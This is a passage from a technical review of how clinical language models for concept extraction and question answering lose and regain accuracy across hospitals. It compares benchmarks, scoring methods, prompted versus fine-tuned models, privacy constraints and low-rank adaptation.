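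|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own relation test | – | 0.949 | 0.931 |
| emrQA templates with new medical terms | 12 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| Paraphrases of emrQA questions | 21 | 0.573 | 0.620 |
| New kinds of question | 17 | 0.354 | 0.488 |
| All new questions | 50 | 0.533 | 0.602 |

DocReader lost 42 points overall and ClinicalBERT lost 33, so a drop as large as the one in Pakistan can occur within the United States. These losses occurred even though the Boston hospital wasn't an entirely new source, since the relation questions use the i2b2 2010 notes and some of those come from there. ClinicalBERT may have lost less because it was pretrained on MIMIC-III.

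The models lost 20 to 23 points even on the first group of questions, which used familiar wording. The rest of the loss came from questions that the templates didn't cover. This is the best evidence that question answering is more fragile than concept extraction. In concept extraction the task is always the same, but in question answering the user's question can differ from the training data, just as the record can. However, the groups are very small, and with 12 questions a single answer can move the average by 8 points.

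Synonyms cause similar trouble. A model that matches words will easily find "Flagyl" in a note if the question says "Flagyl", but may fail if the question uses the drug's generic name, metronidazole. When the researchers replaced terms in the relation questions with synonyms, giving DocReader information from a medical dictionary raised its F1 on those questions by about 5 points. Brand names differ between countries, so a model that relies on matching names could do worse abroad even if the notes were otherwise alike.

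### Generating questions for a new hospital

If a model needs more varied questions about local notes, a program could write them. In *CliniQG4QA*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this on MIMIC-III notes without using any labels from them.

A version of ClinicalBERT first marked passages that might answer a question. A second model predicted the opening words of several suitable questions, such as "What treatment" or "How often", and a third completed them. All three models were trained on emrQA. The team then trained a question-answering model on the resulting question-answer pairs. The researchers reasoned that clinical questions follow similar patterns everywhere, so writing questions should transfer better than answering them.

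Clinical experts put together 1,287 questions on 36 other MIMIC-III notes to test the method. The table shows results for one of the three question generators.

| Training questions | DocReader: exact matches | DocReader: F1 | ClinicalBERT: exact matches | ClinicalBERT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA | 63.5% | 0.800 | 63.2% | 0.796 |
| Generated, one question per passage | 66.0% | 0.794 | 60.9% | 0.769 |
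| Generated, several per passage with predicted openings | 71.1% | 0.841 | 66.7% | 0.819 |

Training on one generated question per passage slightly lowered F1, so local notes alone were not enough. Generating several questions per passage worked better. Predicting the questions' openings raised F1 the most over training on emrQA, by 4 points for DocReader and 2 for ClinicalBERT, while simpler methods raised it by 1 to 3 points. These gains are modest, but they required no work from the hospital's doctors. Accuracy also rose as the team generated questions from more notes, which a hospital can supply more easily than labels.

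The emrQA-trained models did far better here than on the 50 earlier questions. Their F1 of 0.80 is 13 to 15 points below their earlier scores on emrQA's relation questions, a drop close to the smaller losses in concept extraction. This suggests that question answering may transfer about as well as concept extraction if the questions and answers keep a familiar form. However, the test conditions were favorable to the models. Question generators wrote 975 of the 1,287 questions, which experts checked, and the experts could see the generated questions while writing the other 312. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that using the same generators for training and test questions might bias the results.

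One example shows how word matching fails. A note contains the line "abd pain: suspect secondary to chronic pancreatitis", and the question is why the patient got abdominal pain. The emrQA-trained model answered "5. abd pain", which is only the item's number in the note and the words of the question. A model trained on questions with predicted openings returned the full line, including the cause.

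The first answer is useless, but it scores 0.55 on ROUGE-L when the full line is the reference, because all three of its words appear in the eight-word reference. GatorTron averaged 0.56 on the Pakistani notes before local fine-tuning. An average like that could come from correct answers in the wrong form or from answers that only repeat the question, and these have very different consequences for a doctor.

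### Questions from patients

Newer tests have moved away from templates. ArchEHR-QA, a competition held in 2025 and 2026, uses questions that patients or their relatives posted on an online health forum. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025, *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*) matched each post to the discharge summary of another patient with a similar history. They edited details that didn't fit, for example by changing "mother" to "father", but left the question itself alone. The questions are therefore real, although nobody asked them about these records.

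For each note excerpt, clinicians labelled the sentences that a good answer must use and wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. A system must write its own answer within that limit and cite the sentences that support it. Half of its score is the F1 of its citations. The other half is an average of six measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, of how closely its text resembles the reference.

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that the best system in the 2025 round had a citation F1 of 0.588. About half of the sentences it cited were essential, and it found 72% of the essential ones. The highest BLEU score of any team was 0.084, and the highest ROUGE score was 0.248. GatorTron scored 0.91 on BLEU and 0.95 on ROUGE-L with emrQA, but emrQA's reference answers are lines copied from the notes, so these higher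 scores don't show that GatorTron is the better system.

The organisers scored the text twice, first against the essential sentences from the note together with the questions, and then against the clinicians' answers once those were ready. The team from DMIS Lab fell from first to last of 24 on text similarity, and the change of reference lowered its ROUGE score by 34 points, from 0.465 to 0.127, for the same patients and hospital. The smallest ROUGE-L loss in the Pakistani study, where the reference answers also came from a different source, was 35 points.

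Scoring answers by their overlap with the note mainly rewards copying. In their earlier experiments, Soni and Demner-Fushman included a simple program that copied the note sentences most similar to the question. Its average similarity score was 45% when the reference was the note text, while no language model exceeded 34%. The program's score fell to 30%, among the lowest, when clinicians' answers were the reference instead.

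### How often the answers were right

In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students rated each of 2,800 answers from 28 systems. By majority vote, 46% of the answers fully answered the question, 27% partly answered it and 21% did not. The students reached no majority on the rest. These figures average strong and weak systems from 2025, so they probably understate what the best current models can do. The ratings are also rough, since all three students gave the same grade to only 40% of the answers.

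The researchers then checked whether automatic scores ranked the systems in the same order as the students did. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.44 for ROUGE-1, which measured single-word overlap with the clinicians' answers, so about 72% of pairs were in the same order. For BLEU against the note's own sentences, tau was −0.39, so a higher score usually went with a lower ranking from the students.

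Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that automatic scores can rank systems if clinicians write the reference answers. That seems fair, but they also found that these scores are less reliable for individual answers. A hospital needs to know how many answers are wrong and how dangerous the mistakes are, which it can't learn from a ranking.

Some of the errors reported in the dataset paper would barely affect a measure of wording. One answer correctly stated that a patient received antibiotics for pneumonia, but attributed the decision to low oxygen levels on a chest X-ray, which can't show them. Another stated that the note contained no specific order for taking the medication, although the note included instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. Checking citations would also miss some errors, because some answers cited the right sentence but misreported it.

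### One hospital again

The 2026 competition has 167 cases and four separate tasks, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Systems rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words, find the sentences needed to answer it, write an answer, and match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence. The second and fourth tasks use F1 over sentences, so a system's wording does not affect its score. The written answers still get BLEU and ROUGE scores, alongside measures of meaning and medical content.

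Few teams could train a model for this task in the usual way, because the organisers released only 20 cases for development. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) explains that it relied on written instructions to existing models because labelled data was lacking.

Both rounds of the competition took their notes from MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV. The notes cover intensive care and emergency patients, but they all come from the same Boston hospital, so the competition can't measure how much accuracy a system loses at other hospitals. Older question sets have much the same limitation. Bardhan and colleagues reviewed work up to September 2023 and found that most question sets on free-text notes used either MIMIC-III or the n2c2 collections.

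The sentence-level tasks would be better than BLEU or ROUGE-L for comparing hospitals, because doctors at a second hospital could mark the essential sentences without having to match anyone's writing style. The doctors would still need common rules for marking them. When clinicians reviewed the first set of labels for ArchEHR-QA, they agreed with only 77% of them, and their most common change was to downgrade a sentence from essential to helpful.

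## General-purpose models used without local training

A hospital could skip local fine-tuning and instead prompt a general-purpose model, which means giving it written instructions for labelling notes. In the Pakistani study, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had a higher F1 on three-label concept extraction than all four models trained on the local notes, but the published table suggests that the team calculated ChatGPT's F1 more leniently. Newer studies are a better guide. In most of them, prompted models do well at deciding whether a condition appears in a note, but often do badly at marking every item in it.

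### ChatGPT's scores in Pakistan

The table compares ChatGPT with the four clinical BERT models after local fine-tuning.

| Task and score | ChatGPT, American notes | ChatGPT, Pakistani notes | Locally tuned models, Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels (F1) | 0.7667 | 0.9097 | 0.7819–0.8334 |
| Nine labels (F1) | 0.7496 | 0.8853 | 0.8575–0.9146 |
| Question answering (ROUGE-L) | 0.6264 | 0.7420 | 0.7911–0.8966 |
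| Question answering (BLEU) | 0.5651 | 0.6621 | 0.7311–0.8475 |

With three labels, ChatGPT beat the best locally tuned model, BioMegatron, by nearly 8 points. With nine labels it beat only GatorTron, and in question answering it lost to all four locally tuned models. The question-answering result may understate ChatGPT's accuracy, because chatbots tend to paraphrase, which lowers both scores.

Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest two reasons for ChatGPT's good results in Pakistan. They call both speculative because OpenAI has not fully disclosed what text it used for training. The first is that ChatGPT learned from a much wider range of text than the clinical BERT models, which may make it less sensitive to an unfamiliar style of note. The second is that OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's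 outputs and further training favours the kind they prefer.

They attribute the weaker American scores to scoring rules that require exact words and boundaries, which put a model that generates free text at a disadvantage. But the labelling schemes were the same in Pakistan, so this should have lowered ChatGPT's scores there too.

The 14-point rise from American to Pakistani notes is also weak evidence that ChatGPT stays accurate at a new hospital. The team fine-tuned it on neither collection, so both scores are external, and there is no score from a training hospital to compare them with. The difference probably reflects how hard each set of notes is, or how closely each team's criteria for labelling a problem or a treatment match those ChatGPT applies.

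### An F1 score on a different scale

ChatGPT's concept-extraction scores have an odd feature. In all four tests, its recall is identical to its accuracy.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Published F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, US | 0.8114 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | 0.7667 | 0.7849 |
| Three labels, Pakistan | 0.9214 | 0.9118 | 0.9118 | 0.9097 | 0.9166 |
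| Nine labels, US | 0.9124 | 0.6978 | 0.6978 | 0.7496 | 0.7908 |
| Nine labels, Pakistan | 0.9156 | 0.8716 | 0.8716 | 0.8853 | 0.8931 |

None of the other models shows this. Locally tuned BioMegatron, for example, had a recall of 0.8341 and an accuracy of 0.9399 on the Pakistani notes with three labels.

Recall and accuracy are always equal if someone calculates recall separately for each label and then averages the results by class size, so that common labels count for more. Suppose a test has N tokens. Let nₖ be the number whose correct label is k, and cₖ the number of those that the model labels correctly. The recall for label k is cₖ/nₖ, and its weight in the average is nₖ/N. The average is therefore

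Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (cₖ/nₖ) = (Σₖ cₖ)/N

The class sizes cancel, and what remains is the number of correct tokens divided by the number of all tokens, which is the accuracy.

The published F1 scores fit this explanation. An average of per-label F1 scores, weighted in the same way as precision and recall, cannot exceed the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. All four of ChatGPT's F1 scores are below that harmonic mean. In the Pakistani three-label test, its F1 is below both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a harmonic mean. The BERT models' F1 scores do match the harmonic mean. ChatGPT's concept-extraction scores are also the only ones in the table without an uncertainty interval, so the team probably calculated them separately.

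The scoring method matters because the average can include the label O, which is common and usually easy to get right. For the imaginary model's output on the pulmonary oedema sentence, the F1 averaged over all labels, weighted by class size, is 0.74, compared with 0.57 for exact phrases and 0.67 for single concept tokens. The gap would usually be wider in real notes, where O is more common.

The study reports accuracy for every model, so the models can be compared on that measure. On the Pakistani notes, the locally tuned models were more accurate than ChatGPT in both tasks. With three labels, their accuracies were 0.934 to 0.953, against 0.912 for ChatGPT. With nine labels, they were 0.973 to 0.976, against 0.872, so ChatGPT mislabelled about five times as many tokens.

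This inference from the published table holds only if the accuracy figures cover the same tokens for every model, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. ChatGPT's accuracy on the American nine-label notes was only 0.698, while BERT models tuned in Pakistan reached 0.934 or more on those notes despite poor F1 scores. A model that marked nothing would almost certainly beat 0.698. Either ChatGPT labelled very many ordinary words as concepts, or the team scored it only on tokens that the annotators had labelled. In the second case the accuracies aren't comparable, and neither are the F1 scores, because ChatGPT's would leave out its false positives on ordinary words. The claim that an untrained ChatGPT beat local fine-tuning on concept extraction is therefore unproven at best.

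### Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same text

Early comparisons favoured fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which a fine-tuned BERT-type model with clinical pretraining outperformed the much larger GPT-3. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, but fine-tuned models have often still performed much better on tasks that require a complete list of items.

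Arzideh, Schäfer, Allende-Cid and colleagues (2025), in *From BERT to generative AI*, used 2,013 pathology reports and 413 radiology reports in a study of lung cancer patients. Medical students had marked the clinical details in the reports. At Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on finding names, dates, addresses and other personal data in French notes. Two more papers compared models on Japanese text. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested only models that anyone can download, and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) used primary care notes and included a commercial model.

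| Study | Model working from instructions | F1 | Fine-tuned model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arzideh and colleagues | Several large language models | 0.18–0.30 | BERT-type models | 0.87–0.88 (pathology), up to 0.78 (radiology) |
| *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* | Phi4, 14 billion parameters | 0.34 | CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model | 0.94 |
| *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.30 | NICT-BERT | 0.84 |
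| *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 0.875 | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.906 |

In the lung cancer study, most of the items the large models marked were correct, but the models missed most of the items they should have found. If their precision was 0.9, an F1 between 0.18 and 0.30 means they found only 10% to 18% of the items. Arzideh and colleagues suggest that the models became too cautious, and that a follow-up instruction to return more items might help. They call their method "instruction-based", a term that can also cover models with some fine-tuning, so the result may not reflect prompting alone.

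The two overall scores from Lausanne seem to be different kinds of average, as with ChatGPT's F1, so they may not be directly comparable. A plain average over the seven types of personal data still shows a large gap, with 0.90 for CamemBERT and about 0.39 for the best prompted models. Five of the six prompted models scored zero on patients' names. One of the five, Meditron3-8B, answered "John Doe" every time, and the researchers suspect that its safety training interfered with the task. CamemBERT had learned from 3,010 labelled documents from the same hospital, far more than the 120 notes in Pakistan.

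The experiment in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* is the most informative of the four because it tested the same models with and without fine-tuning. Given only instructions, all nine of its main large models scored below two fine-tuned BERT models. After fine-tuning, all eight with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. The large models were evidently capable of the task but lacked training on how these annotators labelled. This agrees with the American experiment in which fine-tuned LLaMA models beat BERT on notes from an unseen source.

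Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the Japanese primary care notes. It scored only 3 points below a Gemma model fine-tuned on 500 notes, and the interval for the difference ran from 3.5 points in Claude's favour to 14 in Gemma's. The study is too small to show which was better, but a hospital using Claude would have had a usable system without training anything.

Fine-tuning can also do harm if the training labels are poor. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned GatorTron base with Llama 3.1-70B and MedGemma-27B, which were prompted without training on the task, at identifying where a patient's lung cancer had spread. All three did fairly well, but the two prompted models were more robust when the wording was subtle and when the cancer had spread to the brain or the rest of the central nervous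 system. GatorTron was trained on a cancer registry's records, and Balaji and colleagues think that errors in those records may have reduced its accuracy. Using registry labels means that no doctor has to label the notes, but a model fine-tuned on them can learn the registry's mistakes.

### Yes-or-no questions about a note

Prompting works best when the model has to make a decision about a whole passage, rather than find every mention or match where an annotator marked each one's start and end. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes from two American hospitals, using a separate prompt for each condition and note.

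Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 72.5 out of 100, followed by Qwen 2 72B (72.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72.2). GPT-4o scored 70.7. The intervals overlap, so the order means little, but the result is important for hospitals that can't use a commercial service, because anyone can download Llama and Qwen. Mukherjee and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, so their study can't show whether local training would have done better.

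F1 scores also varied widely between conditions, which an overall score of 72 does not show. For hypertension, the GPT and Claude models scored about 93. For drug abuse they scored about 77, while the Llama and Qwen models, averaged over all sizes, scored 12 and 18. Only nine of the 380 notes mentioned drug abuse, so those figures are very uncertain. For a hospital that wants to find patients with one condition, the score for that condition is still more useful than the average.

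*Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores with newer models. The team tested seven OpenAI models on 226 passages from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.89 at identifying which of seven social topics, such as housing or food, a passage covered. The smaller o4-mini did best on 23 finer categories, with an F1 of 0.88. The team's own keyword rules had a precision of 0.96 on the seven topics but a recall of only 0.68. For instance, they did not count a patient who "owns multiple homes" as having secure housing.

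These scores are probably higher than the models would get on whole notes. The team used its keywords to select the passages and kept only 150 characters on either side, so the models had little text to search, and the test left out any cases the keywords missed. The models produced few false alarms in a further test on 500 unselected passages, but only 42 of them contained a relevant social factor. Wang and colleagues conclude that recent prompted models can match the scores other teams report for fine-tuned ones. That may be true, but the other teams used different notes and labels, and nobody fine-tuned a model on these passages.

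GPT-5 is also the newest commercial model in these hospital studies, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. But a newer model may not fix a given hospital's problem. In the study of 29 conditions, Qwen 2.5 72B scored more than 4 points below the older Qwen 2 72B because it missed more true cases.

### Boundaries, long lists of labels and local habits

Results differ between these studies largely because the models had to produce different types of output. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Data Extraction from Pathology Reports Using Llama 3.1* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B returned clinically important information as structured data with an accuracy of 98%. Arzideh and colleagues found large models unsuitable for pathology reports, but the models they tested had to list every entity of many types. The Lausanne team found a similar contrast between tasks with a single set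 of models. When the researchers inserted two sentences about a purple dinosaur into long discharge letters, Llama 3.1 8B found the dinosaur's colour almost every time. The same model scored 0.20 on personal data and 0.21 on the side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The dinosaur is easy to find because it is unrelated to the rest of the letter, whereas a skin rash may have several causes, and the model has to decide whether the treatment was one of them.

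Prompted models lose further points when the text they mark must match exactly. On the Japanese clinical text, GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.265 under relaxed scoring and 0.131 under exact scoring. The two fine-tuned BERT models lost only 4 and 7 points from the same change. But GPT-OSS was already far behind them under relaxed scoring, so better boundaries alone would not have closed the gap.

Long lists of labels are a problem even for strong models. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025) tested models on assigning codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but accuracy fell as the codes became more specific. The models did relatively well on I25 (chronic heart disease caused by poor blood supply) but scored near zero on Y92 (where an injury happened) and Z51 (visits for care such as chemotherapy).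 Whether a hospital uses codes like Y92 and Z51 probably depends as much on its coding habits as on the note, and a model is unlikely to match those habits if the prompt doesn't describe them.

Local habits can affect even simple yes-or-no labels. In the study of 29 conditions, a medical student labelled the notes from the National Institutes of Health and recorded peptic ulcer disease in 4% of them. A first-year radiology resident labelled the notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and recorded it in 24%. The patients differed, but 24% is high, and the resident may have used a broader definition, for example by counting patients who took drugs to reduce stomach acid. A model that used a stricter definition would then be marked wrong on many of the Boston notes. Nobody had both people label the same notes, so the study can't separate the effect of the patients from that of the labelling.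 The prompt also didn't specify whether a past condition should count.

A fine-tuned model would learn whatever definition its training labels follow, which is useful if the hospital wants that definition but harmful otherwise. The advantage of a prompt is that a doctor can read the definition in it and object.

### Examples and guidelines in the prompt

Users can put some of this local knowledge into the prompt. The simplest method is to add a few labelled examples, which doesn't change the model's parameters. *FMI@SU ToxHabits* (2026) used this method with GPT-4.1 to extract mentions of habits such as smoking and drug use from Spanish clinical texts. Three to seven random examples raised F1 by about 6 points in development tests. On some measures, GPT-4.1 without examples did about as well as a fine-tuned Spanish clinical model. However, with examples it beat a plain dictionary of terms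 by only about 2 points, and its final F1 was 0.65.

Wang and colleagues found smaller gains. The table shows how five examples changed the models' errors on the 23 social categories, out of 322 correct labels.

| Model | False alarms, without → with examples | Missed labels, without → with examples | F1, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 → 58 | 48 → 50 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| o4-mini | 55 → 37 | 33 → 39 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
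| GPT-5-mini | 100 → 78 | 24 → 33 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 54 → 37 | 40 → 50 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

The examples made every model less likely to assign a label. GPT-5 gave 17 fewer false alarms but missed 10 more labels, and its F1 didn't change. For a hospital that wants to offer help to every patient without secure housing, the additional missed labels could matter more than the reduction in false alarms.

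The choice of examples mattered a little. Precision on the finer categories was 0.90 when the examples were cases on which the human annotators had disagreed, with an explanation of the final decision, and 0.86 when they were easy cases. This is probably because a capable model can already handle easy cases, so examples are more useful where the hospital's rules are unclear. Among the instructions tested, a strict prompt that demanded explicit evidence gave the highest precision, and a liberal one that accepted reasonable guesses gave the highest recall.

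Instructions don't always work, though. For example, o4-mini sometimes assigned labels that contradicted the definitions in its prompt, or reported past circumstances as current. It also assigned labels based on suggestive evidence that fell short of what the guidelines required.

General-purpose models seem to do better with full guidelines and more examples. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4, given one example, had an F1 of 0.65 on the social history notes from Boston and Seattle. That is 22 points below o4-mini's score with the full guidelines and 50 examples, although part of the gap is because o4-mini is a newer model and was scored more leniently.

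Five examples in a prompt can't cover many local habits. If a hospital has 40 abbreviations that outsiders misread, most won't appear. *NER-D* (2026), which compares methods on general German text, points out that fine-tuning can draw on hundreds of notes. In that comparison, prompted models averaged exact-match F1 scores of only 0.43 to 0.51, and GPT-5.4 mini did no better than Gemma 4 12B, which is small enough to run locally. This suggests that exact labels are hard to specify in a prompt in any field, even with a recent model.

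Someone also has to label the examples, and the model must process them again with every new note. At Mass General Brigham, the estimated cost with five examples was $0.029 per passage for GPT-5 and $0.008 for o4-mini, or $29,000 and $8,000 for a million passages. Handling one request at a time, o4-mini would take about 102 days to process a million passages, though a hospital could run many requests in parallel.

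### Privacy rules and smaller models

The most capable general-purpose models run on their developers' or cloud companies' computers, so a hospital has to send its notes outside to use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States restrict this, but neither law rules out cloud services altogether. Mass General Brigham, for example, ran OpenAI's models inside its own HIPAA-compliant area of Microsoft's cloud. Many hospitals have no such arrangement, and at Lausanne, regulatory restrictions prevented the researchers from using any outside service for patient data.

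The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Balaji and colleagues considered only such models so that patient data would stay in their institution's secure system. Hardware limits which of these models a hospital can run. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. The Lausanne team had only 72 gigabytes, spread over three graphics processors that were too old to support this format. Each parameter therefore took four bytes, so even a model with 24 billion parameters needed 96 gigabytes, and the team had to move part of it into the computer's slower main memory. A BERT model with 110 million parameters needs less than half a gigabyte and would run on an ordinary laptop.

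Privacy rules and limited budgets therefore push hospitals towards small models, which are the least reliable when used with only a prompt. In the study of 29 conditions, larger open-weight models had much better precision than smaller ones but only slightly better recall. Llama 3.2 1B found 90% of the true conditions, but only 20% of its positive answers were right. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, found the same pattern at a hospital in Calgary, Canada, where Llama 3.2 3B had an average recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.4. A model that answers yes to nearly everything has high recall but would give doctors many false alarms.

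Larger open-weight models are a realistic option for a hospital with the hardware to run them. The results for Llama 3.3 70B support this, as does *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (2026), which tested 17 commercial and open-source systems on German diagnosis lists. The systems had to calculate a standard score for how serious a patient's other illnesses are. Both kinds of system agreed substantially with the experts, and the best system matched their scores in 78.5% of cases. That is good for a model without local training, but more than one in five of its scores were still wrong.

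Hospitals that can run only small models have the strongest reason to fine-tune them, though the Lausanne team ruled out fine-tuning because it needs extra computing power that many hospitals lack. Size still mattered after fine-tuning in the Japanese primary care study, where Gemma with 27 billion parameters scored 8 points higher than a version with 2 billion. Wang and colleagues suggest having a large commercial model label a sample of notes, then training a small local model on the results. Only the sample would have to leave the hospital, but the local model would learn the larger one's mistakes unless doctors corrected the labels first.

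## How much local fine-tuning recovers, and what it costs

Local fine-tuning usually recovers more than half of the accuracy that a model loses at a new hospital, and sometimes nearly all of it. About a hundred labelled notes are often enough for concept extraction. A hospital needs fewer of its own labelled notes if it can also use some from elsewhere, but it almost always still needs some. Fine-tuning a small model takes little computing, so most of the effort is the time clinicians spend labelling notes, which each new hospital has to repeat.

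### What training changes in a model

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, stored in large tables called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight slightly after each batch of labelled examples. BERT-type models are small enough for this. A model with 8 billion parameters is harder to train because the usual procedure also stores, for each weight, the latest correction and two running averages of earlier ones. At four numbers per weight, that makes 32 billion numbers, which take up at least 64 gigabytes.

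Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 4,096, which makes 131,072 in total, or 0.8% of the original. The rank limits how complicated the change can be, since every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B.

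Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, used rank 8 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in each model. Because the original weights stay fixed, researchers can also compress them. Lenz and colleagues stored Llama 3.3 70B at four bits per weight, which takes about 35 gigabytes instead of 140, and trained it on two graphics processors. A team at Bordeaux University Hospital also combined compression with low-rank adaptation to remove personal details from emergency notes. According to *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, the team had first tried instructions alone and got no useful results.

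Continued pretraining repeats the original pretraining task on a hospital's own notes, so it needs no labels. It can teach a model local wording, but not the annotators' labelling rules. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) recommends that hospitals train its model on their own records before using it. This model is different from the ClinicalBERT of Alsentzer and colleagues.

### From intensive care in Boston to psychiatry in Oxford

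In *Med7*, Kormilitzin, Vaci and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to extract drug names and six details of each prescription. They trained it on intensive care notes from Boston, including the n2c2 2018 collection, and then tried it on mental health records from Oxford. A clinician labelled 670 Oxford notes under the n2c2 guidelines. The team used 536 for local fine-tuning and the other 134 for testing.

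The table gives F1 scores that count partial overlaps as correct.

| Item | Boston model, Boston notes | Boston model, Oxford notes | After local fine-tuning, Oxford notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| Strength | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.955 |
| Form | 0.965 | 0.581 | 0.946 |
| Dosage | 0.931 | 0.535 | 0.734 |
| Frequency | 0.979 | 0.487 | 0.942 |
| Route | 0.964 | 0.469 | 0.909 |
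| Duration | 0.901 | 0.192 | 0.908 |
| All items | 0.957 | 0.762 | 0.944 |

Overall, local fine-tuning recovered 18.2 of the 19.5 points lost, or 93%. Even before fine-tuning, the Boston model did well on drug names and strengths, which look much the same in both countries. It did worse on frequencies, because British doctors write "OD" for every day, "BD" for twice daily and "nocte" for at night. It missed 114 frequencies and labelled another 40 as routes, perhaps because American notes abbreviate routes in a similar way, as in "PO" for by mouth.

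The largest gain was in durations. The Boston model found 18 exactly before local fine-tuning and 177 afterwards. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a table with 178 durations and the second from a table with 211, although both should cover the same 134 notes. The paper's description of the test set lists 215. Even if the first table left out 37 of these and the model had found them all, its recall before fine-tuning would have been only 26%, so the improvement is real.

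Durations also make up 13% of the labelled items in the Oxford notes but only 1.3% in the n2c2 notes, even though Kormilitzin and colleagues describe the pattern as the same in both. Psychiatric notes contain many time spans, such as how long a patient has felt low, and the Oxford clinician may have labelled some that the n2c2 annotators would have ignored because they had nothing to do with a prescription. If so, part of the gain from fine-tuning would come from learning how one clinician read the guidelines. The Pakistani results have the same uncertainty.

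### Three hospital trusts in London

The Oxford experiment used only labelled notes. In *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020), Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues added unlabelled and labelled local notes in separate steps, so their results show how much each contributed.

MedCAT looks up phrases in a large medical vocabulary and then decides which concept an ambiguous phrase refers to. For example, "hr" can mean hour or heart rate. It learns from unlabelled notes by starting with names that have only one possible meaning. Each time such a name appears, MedCAT turns the surrounding words into a list of numbers, V(context), and updates its record of the concept's typical surroundings:

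V(concept) ← V(concept) + (1/C) × (1 − s) × V(context)

Here C is the number of times the concept has appeared so far, and s is the similarity between the new context and the record. An unfamiliar context therefore changes the record more than a familiar one. When "hr" appears later, MedCAT compares its context with the records for both concepts. Training on labelled notes uses the same update, but a clinician supplies the right concept.

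The team trained MedCAT at King's College Hospital on 17 million unlabelled documents and 3,358 labelled examples. It then shared the model, but no patient records, with University College London Hospitals (UCLH) and South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust. The table shows the average F1 on common conditions. Each row adds to the training in the row above.

| Training | King's | UCLH | South London and Maudsley |
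|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | – | – |
| Unlabelled Boston notes | 0.840 | – | – |
| Unlabelled King's notes | 0.889 | – | – |
| Labelled King's examples | 0.947 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| Unlabelled notes from the new trust | – | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Labelled examples from the new trust | – | 0.926 | 0.945 |

The model lost 4.4 points at UCLH and 6.2 at the mental health trust. Local training recovered 52% of the first loss and 97% of the second. Unlabelled notes contributed only 0.2 points at UCLH but 2.2 at the mental health trust. This makes sense because UCLH treats much the same kinds of patient as King's, while psychiatric notes contain more language that was not in the model's original training data.

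The abstract reports "strong transferability (F1>0.94) between hospitals", but the model never reached 0.94 at UCLH, even with local training. UCLH had only 499 labelled examples, which may explain why local training recovered less there than at the mental health trust, which had 1,425. The annotation also differed. At the mental health trust, the team discarded examples on which its two annotators disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. At UCLH, an experienced clinician settled disagreements, and those examples stayed in the dataset.

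### What unlabelled notes add

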